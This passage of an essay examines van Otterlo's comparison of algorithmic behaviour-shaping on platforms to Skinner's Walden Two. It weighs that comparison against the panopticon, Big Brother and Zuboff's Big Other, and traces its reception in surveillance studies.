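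All four premises could hold in such a library. It could vary what visitors encounter and record what they do, and a program rewarded for loans would search for whatever increased them. If the program built a reading habit in visitors, it would have changed them toward a goal the library had chosen. Anyone who accepts the argument against Facebook has to say either that the library would also be controlling its visitors or that the argument needs a fifth premise about whose interests the goal serves.

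Assuming that the goals are good would not be enough, because the reward can differ from the goal. A library wants people to read, but the program's reward would count loans. A visitor who borrows ten short thrillers and finishes none would earn the program ten times as much reward as one who borrows a long history of Europe and spends a month reading it. Van Otterlo acknowledges that a project like BLIIPS easily raises problems of monitoring, surveillance and experimentation.

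The library could run its experiments more responsibly than many online platforms do. Puschmann and Bozdag discuss the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for acceptable social experiments, which include informed consent, approval by democratically legitimate bodies, a way for subjects to influence or stop the experiment, protection of vulnerable people and a careful increase in scale. They judge that many online platforms fail to meet these conditions. A public library could ask its town council for approval, explain the experiment at the entrance, begin with one set of shelves and let people use the library without the app. But opting out would be incomplete, because visitors who left their phones at home would still walk past shelves that an algorithm had arranged using everyone else's data.

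## The Walden comparison and its reception in surveillance studies

Van Otterlo took his image from *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about people who are controlled but feel free. The two best-known images of surveillance, the panopticon and Big Brother, both depend on people feeling watched. In van Otterlo's library, the rearranged shelves could change what visitors borrow even if they didn't feel watched.

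Writers on surveillance rarely used novels at the time. *Metaphors of Surveillance* (2014), posted on Schneier on Security a month before van Otterlo's article appeared, quotes a study of 133 articles from more than 60 news outlets. The study found metaphors for surveillance in 91% of the articles, but only 8% drew on literature, and it described "a failure of imagination" in how they did so.

### Control without feeling watched

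The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a type of prison, in the 1780s. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, from which an inspector can see the prisoners without their seeing him. They never know when he is looking, so they behave as if he always were, even when the tower is empty. Bentham hoped that this would reduce punishment and eventually make the watching unnecessary.

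The headline program, by contrast, has to record real clicks to learn anything, but its readers don't need to know about the recording. Telling them might even distort the results, since some would click differently.

George Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1949, a year after *Walden Two*. In his novel, the ruling Party watches its members through screens in their homes, and posters of Big Brother's face remind them that they are being watched. The Party wants more than obedience, so it tortures the main character, Winston Smith, until he loves Big Brother. Orwell, like Skinner, imagined rulers who change what people want, but the Party uses pain and fear, and Winston knows who is changing him.

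Van Otterlo mentions that Amazon once revoked access to several e-books, including Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while customers were reading them. Those customers were bound to notice. If Amazon had instead moved the novel from the first page of its recommendations to the fifth, fewer people would probably have bought it, and hardly anyone would have noticed.

Van Otterlo still finds the panopticon useful for describing e-readers that track reading, because people who know that someone may be watching may avoid certain books. He also notes that a bookseller can use the same records to pay authors by the number of pages people read. Operant conditioning is a better model for this second case, because an author who finds that cliffhangers earn more than long descriptions has a reason to write more cliffhangers, even if she never thinks about surveillance.

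The contrast is less sharp in the literature on the panopticon itself, which includes both experiments and rewards. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose *Discipline and Punish* (1975) made Bentham's prison a standard image of modern power, also described it as a laboratory for experiments in altering behavior. Bentham designed another panopticon for paupers, who would enter voluntarily but would get no food until they had done their share of the work. But Bentham's prison works only if the prisoners are aware of the inspector, whereas a program that rewards people can work even if they don't know it exists.

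Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is a closer rival to *Walden Two*. Its rulers condition children and keep adults content with a drug and easy pleasures. Architexturez's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a review of Shoshana Zuboff's book of that name, calls Skinner's novel "a kind of Brave New World played straight". Huxley's rulers, though, have mostly settled on their methods. They tried some social experiments in the past but now suppress research that might upset a stable society. Frazier keeps testing and replacing customs, so his community is a better match for a company that constantly runs A/B tests.

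### How far platforms resemble Frazier's community

People can pick a comparison to suit the conclusion they want. In the dispute over Facebook's emotion experiment, Puschmann and Bozdag found that advocates and critics of data science strategically used different analogies. A defender of platforms might compare them to a shop that rearranges its products, which sounds much less alarming than a community that conditions toddlers' behavior.

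Frazier's community in *Walden Two* controls nearly everything around its members, including their food, work and upbringing. A platform controls only what appears on a screen for part of the day, and its users may then have dinner with people who disagree with what they saw there. Skinner put his rats in a box to keep out other influences, but a platform can't keep them out of its users' lives, which may be one reason why most experiments on platforms find small effects.

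The blog essay *The World Will Be Our Skinner Box* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) argues that the Skinner box has grown as digital connections have spread from screens into the physical environment. Van Otterlo likewise describes speakers, refrigerators and sensors that collect data on more of people's physical lives. However, this data collection is still far less extensive than the role of the community in Skinner's *Walden Two*, which raises its members' children.

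Frazier also has a single plan, while the companies that run platforms have different goals. One company wants a user to stay in and watch another episode, while another wants her to go out and catch virtual creatures. Their efforts may partly cancel out, and a user who dislikes one platform can often try another. Both points weaken any warning about a society under one controller.

Competition can still lead companies to act alike without a plan. Suppose ten supermarkets in a town each test what to put beside the checkout, and each finds that chocolate sells best. The town will probably eat more chocolate, though nobody decided that it should. Platforms funded by advertising have a reason to encourage more use, and one that holds back may lose users to the others. In a 2019 article for New Labor Forum, Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism, her name for an economy that profits from predicting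 and modifying behavior, as "compelled by economic imperatives". Frazier can drop a custom that makes people unhappy, but no single supermarket can remove chocolate from every checkout in town. A law could, and Zuboff recalls that Americans once used their power as workers and customers to outlaw the worst injustices of industrial capitalism.

The secrecy of platforms strengthens van Otterlo's warning. Users seldom learn what a platform's programs reward, whereas Castle questions Frazier for most of *Walden Two* and is told what the community is trying to produce and how. Frazier also claims that the conditioning is for the members' own good, but a program that only counts clicks cannot measure whether it benefits users.

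In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) gives a further reason to trust Frazier more than platforms. General Motors, which was the world's largest private employer at its height in 1953, needed the public both as workers and as customers. Google employed only about 48,000 people when she wrote, and its customers are advertisers, so in her view it has little stake in its users' well-being. Frazier's Planners are more like General Motors, since the community would collapse if its members stopped working their four hours a day. But Zuboff overstates the difference, because advertisers pay to reach users, and a platform that drove its users away would have little to sell.

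The adults who moved to Frazier's community consented to it, which also makes it look better than a platform, but their children did not. The children's training is meant to make them content with life there, so their later approval is poor evidence that they would have chosen it. Most adults now on platforms formed at least some of their tastes elsewhere, but that will be less true of people who have used platforms since early childhood.

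Some writers prefer the Skinner box to *Walden Two* as an image. The Frailest Thing uses the box and quotes the blogger Rick Searle, who says people today have inherited "a darker version" of Skinner's vision. The box better represents the lack of consent, since the rat did not volunteer and has no part in the experimenter's purposes. But it leaves out the people in *Walden Two* who like the arrangement and defend it, as many users would defend their favorite apps.

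### Who has used the article

The article's traceable reception is modest, and part of it comes from van Otterlo's own later work, including a 2018 report. There he recalls using Skinner's novel to address the dangers of a "behaviorally conditioned society", which he attributes to what algorithms can now do. He groups the article with warnings by Zuboff, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, which he sees as going beyond "relatively simpler issues such as privacy and data protection" to the effects of algorithms on democracy and free will. In a footnote, he refers readers to a Dutch article for more "surveillance metaphors", so he apparently saw Walden as one useful image among several.

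David Leslie's *Don't "research fast and break things"* cites the article, under the name "von Otterlo", on feedback loops, which are part of the environment social scientists work in. Leslie is mainly worried about these researchers. Many of them depend on platforms, companies and public bodies for data, computing power, funding and careers, and Leslie fears they will pick up the same careless attitude toward the people they study. Leslie's proposals for responsible research do not depend on the comparison with Skinner.

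There appears to be no published criticism aimed directly at the article, but few people have discussed it, so the lack of criticism doesn't imply agreement. Surveillance scholars also didn't need Skinner's novel to move beyond Bentham's panopticon, because they already had other alternatives. Gilles Deleuze had written about "societies of control", which monitor people in open networks instead of enclosed institutions. In 2000, Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson had proposed the "surveillant assemblage", a loose combination of systems that gathers scattered data about people and reassembles them into "data doubles".

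Others have come to similar conclusions without relying on van Otterlo. Aho, writing in *Surveillance & Society* in 2025, argues that testing live products turns users into research subjects and lets designers steer them. Aho bases this argument on theory from Zuboff and the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy.

Aho's most detailed example is Nintendo's fighting game series, *Super Smash Bros*. Expert players of the 2001 version used glitches to slide characters across the screen and recover faster after an attack. The designers removed these techniques from the 2008 version to narrow the gap between beginners and experts, and many experts went back to the old disc. The versions released in 2014 and 2018 collected data on how people played, unless players switched this off, and let Nintendo change the games after selling them. The 2018 game received 28 updates in its first three years. The first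 major update made 139 adjustments to the characters.

According to Aho, players of the 2014 game generally reacted to its updates neutrally or positively. Perhaps the updates improved the game, but Frazier would also expect people to be content with changes someone else had designed for them. Their contentment therefore doesn't show whether the updates were good design or control. The Walden comparison has this problem wherever people are happy with a platform. Nintendo could learn more by telling players what each update changed and why, and letting them choose between the old version and the new one. If most still chose the new version, it would be harder to say that the company had merely steered them into it.

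Skinner himself has become a more common reference. *The behavior economy* (2024), on how behavior became an object of online surveillance, cites Zuboff's 2019 book and Skinner but not van Otterlo. Its references also include Vice President Spiro Agnew's attack on behaviorism in 1972 and a Senate subcommittee's 1974 staff report on behavior modification, both from a period when Americans were arguing about government use of Skinner's methods. In *Technocracy and freedom*, Schulz (2022) traces the dream of steering society by technical means to the utopias that followed Thomas More, and treats *Walden Two* as an influential model that brings this tradition together.

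### Data behaviorism and Big Other

Rouvroy's term "data behaviourism" is close to van Otterlo's concern. Aho uses it broadly, for predicting people's behavior from data and then steering it. Rouvroy puts more emphasis on making the predictions from data alone, without considering people's motives or their own accounts of themselves. Skinner similarly counted a rat's lever presses without considering its motives. For example, a bank practices data behaviorism if it refuses someone a loan because of her shopping records without asking her to explain them.

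However, the bank is only profiling her, while van Otterlo is concerned with experiments. Rouvroy's chapter on the subject appeared in the same 2013 book as van Otterlo's chapter on profiling. They could easily have read each other's work, but appearing in the same book does not show that either influenced the other.

Zuboff's "Big Other" is a broader concept than Walden 3.0. She used the name in 2015 for a "distributed and largely uncontested new expression of power" that arises from networked devices and the companies behind them. She too finds the older images of Big Brother and the panopticon inadequate. Big Brother stands for central command. A prisoner who leaves the panopticon can stop behaving as the inspector wants, but she sees no way out of a world full of connected devices.

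Much of her 2015 article responds to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who had listed four new uses for computer-mediated transactions: data analysis, contracts that a computer can monitor, personalization and continuous experiments. Varian recommended experiments because data on what people already do mostly yields correlations, which is also why the shop needed a comparison group for its diaper coupons. He and van Otterlo agree about the method, although only Varian was recommending it.

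One of Varian's examples of a monitored contract is a car that a lender can stop from starting when the borrower misses payments. Big Other therefore includes coercion, which Frazier rejects and which the borrower will notice. Zuboff also describes life under Big Other as approaching pure stimulus and response. This is a looser kind of behaviorism than Skinner's, in which behavior depends on its consequences.

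Skinner has a larger part in Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She places Big Other within "instrumentarian power", which shapes behavior through digital devices without needing terror, and treats Skinner as an important forerunner. *The goal is to automate us* (2019) describes the 2015 article as one of two essays that gave the first hint of the book. Van Otterlo used *Walden Two* five years before the book came out, but that doesn't make him its source. Zuboff had discussed Skinner's ideas with Skinner himself, who died in 1990, and she wrote that the conversations left her fascinated by a view of human life "fundamentally different from my own".

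Van Otterlo called Zuboff's 2015 article a "related warning", but they differ over the cause of the danger. Zuboff mainly blames a form of capitalism, so a different way of paying for online services should remove much of the danger. Van Otterlo puts more of the blame on what algorithms can do, and on his view a health service or a town council could also misuse them. *Walden Two* supports his view. Members of its fictional community use no money among themselves and nobody is trying to sell them anything, yet the character Castle still calls the place a despotism.
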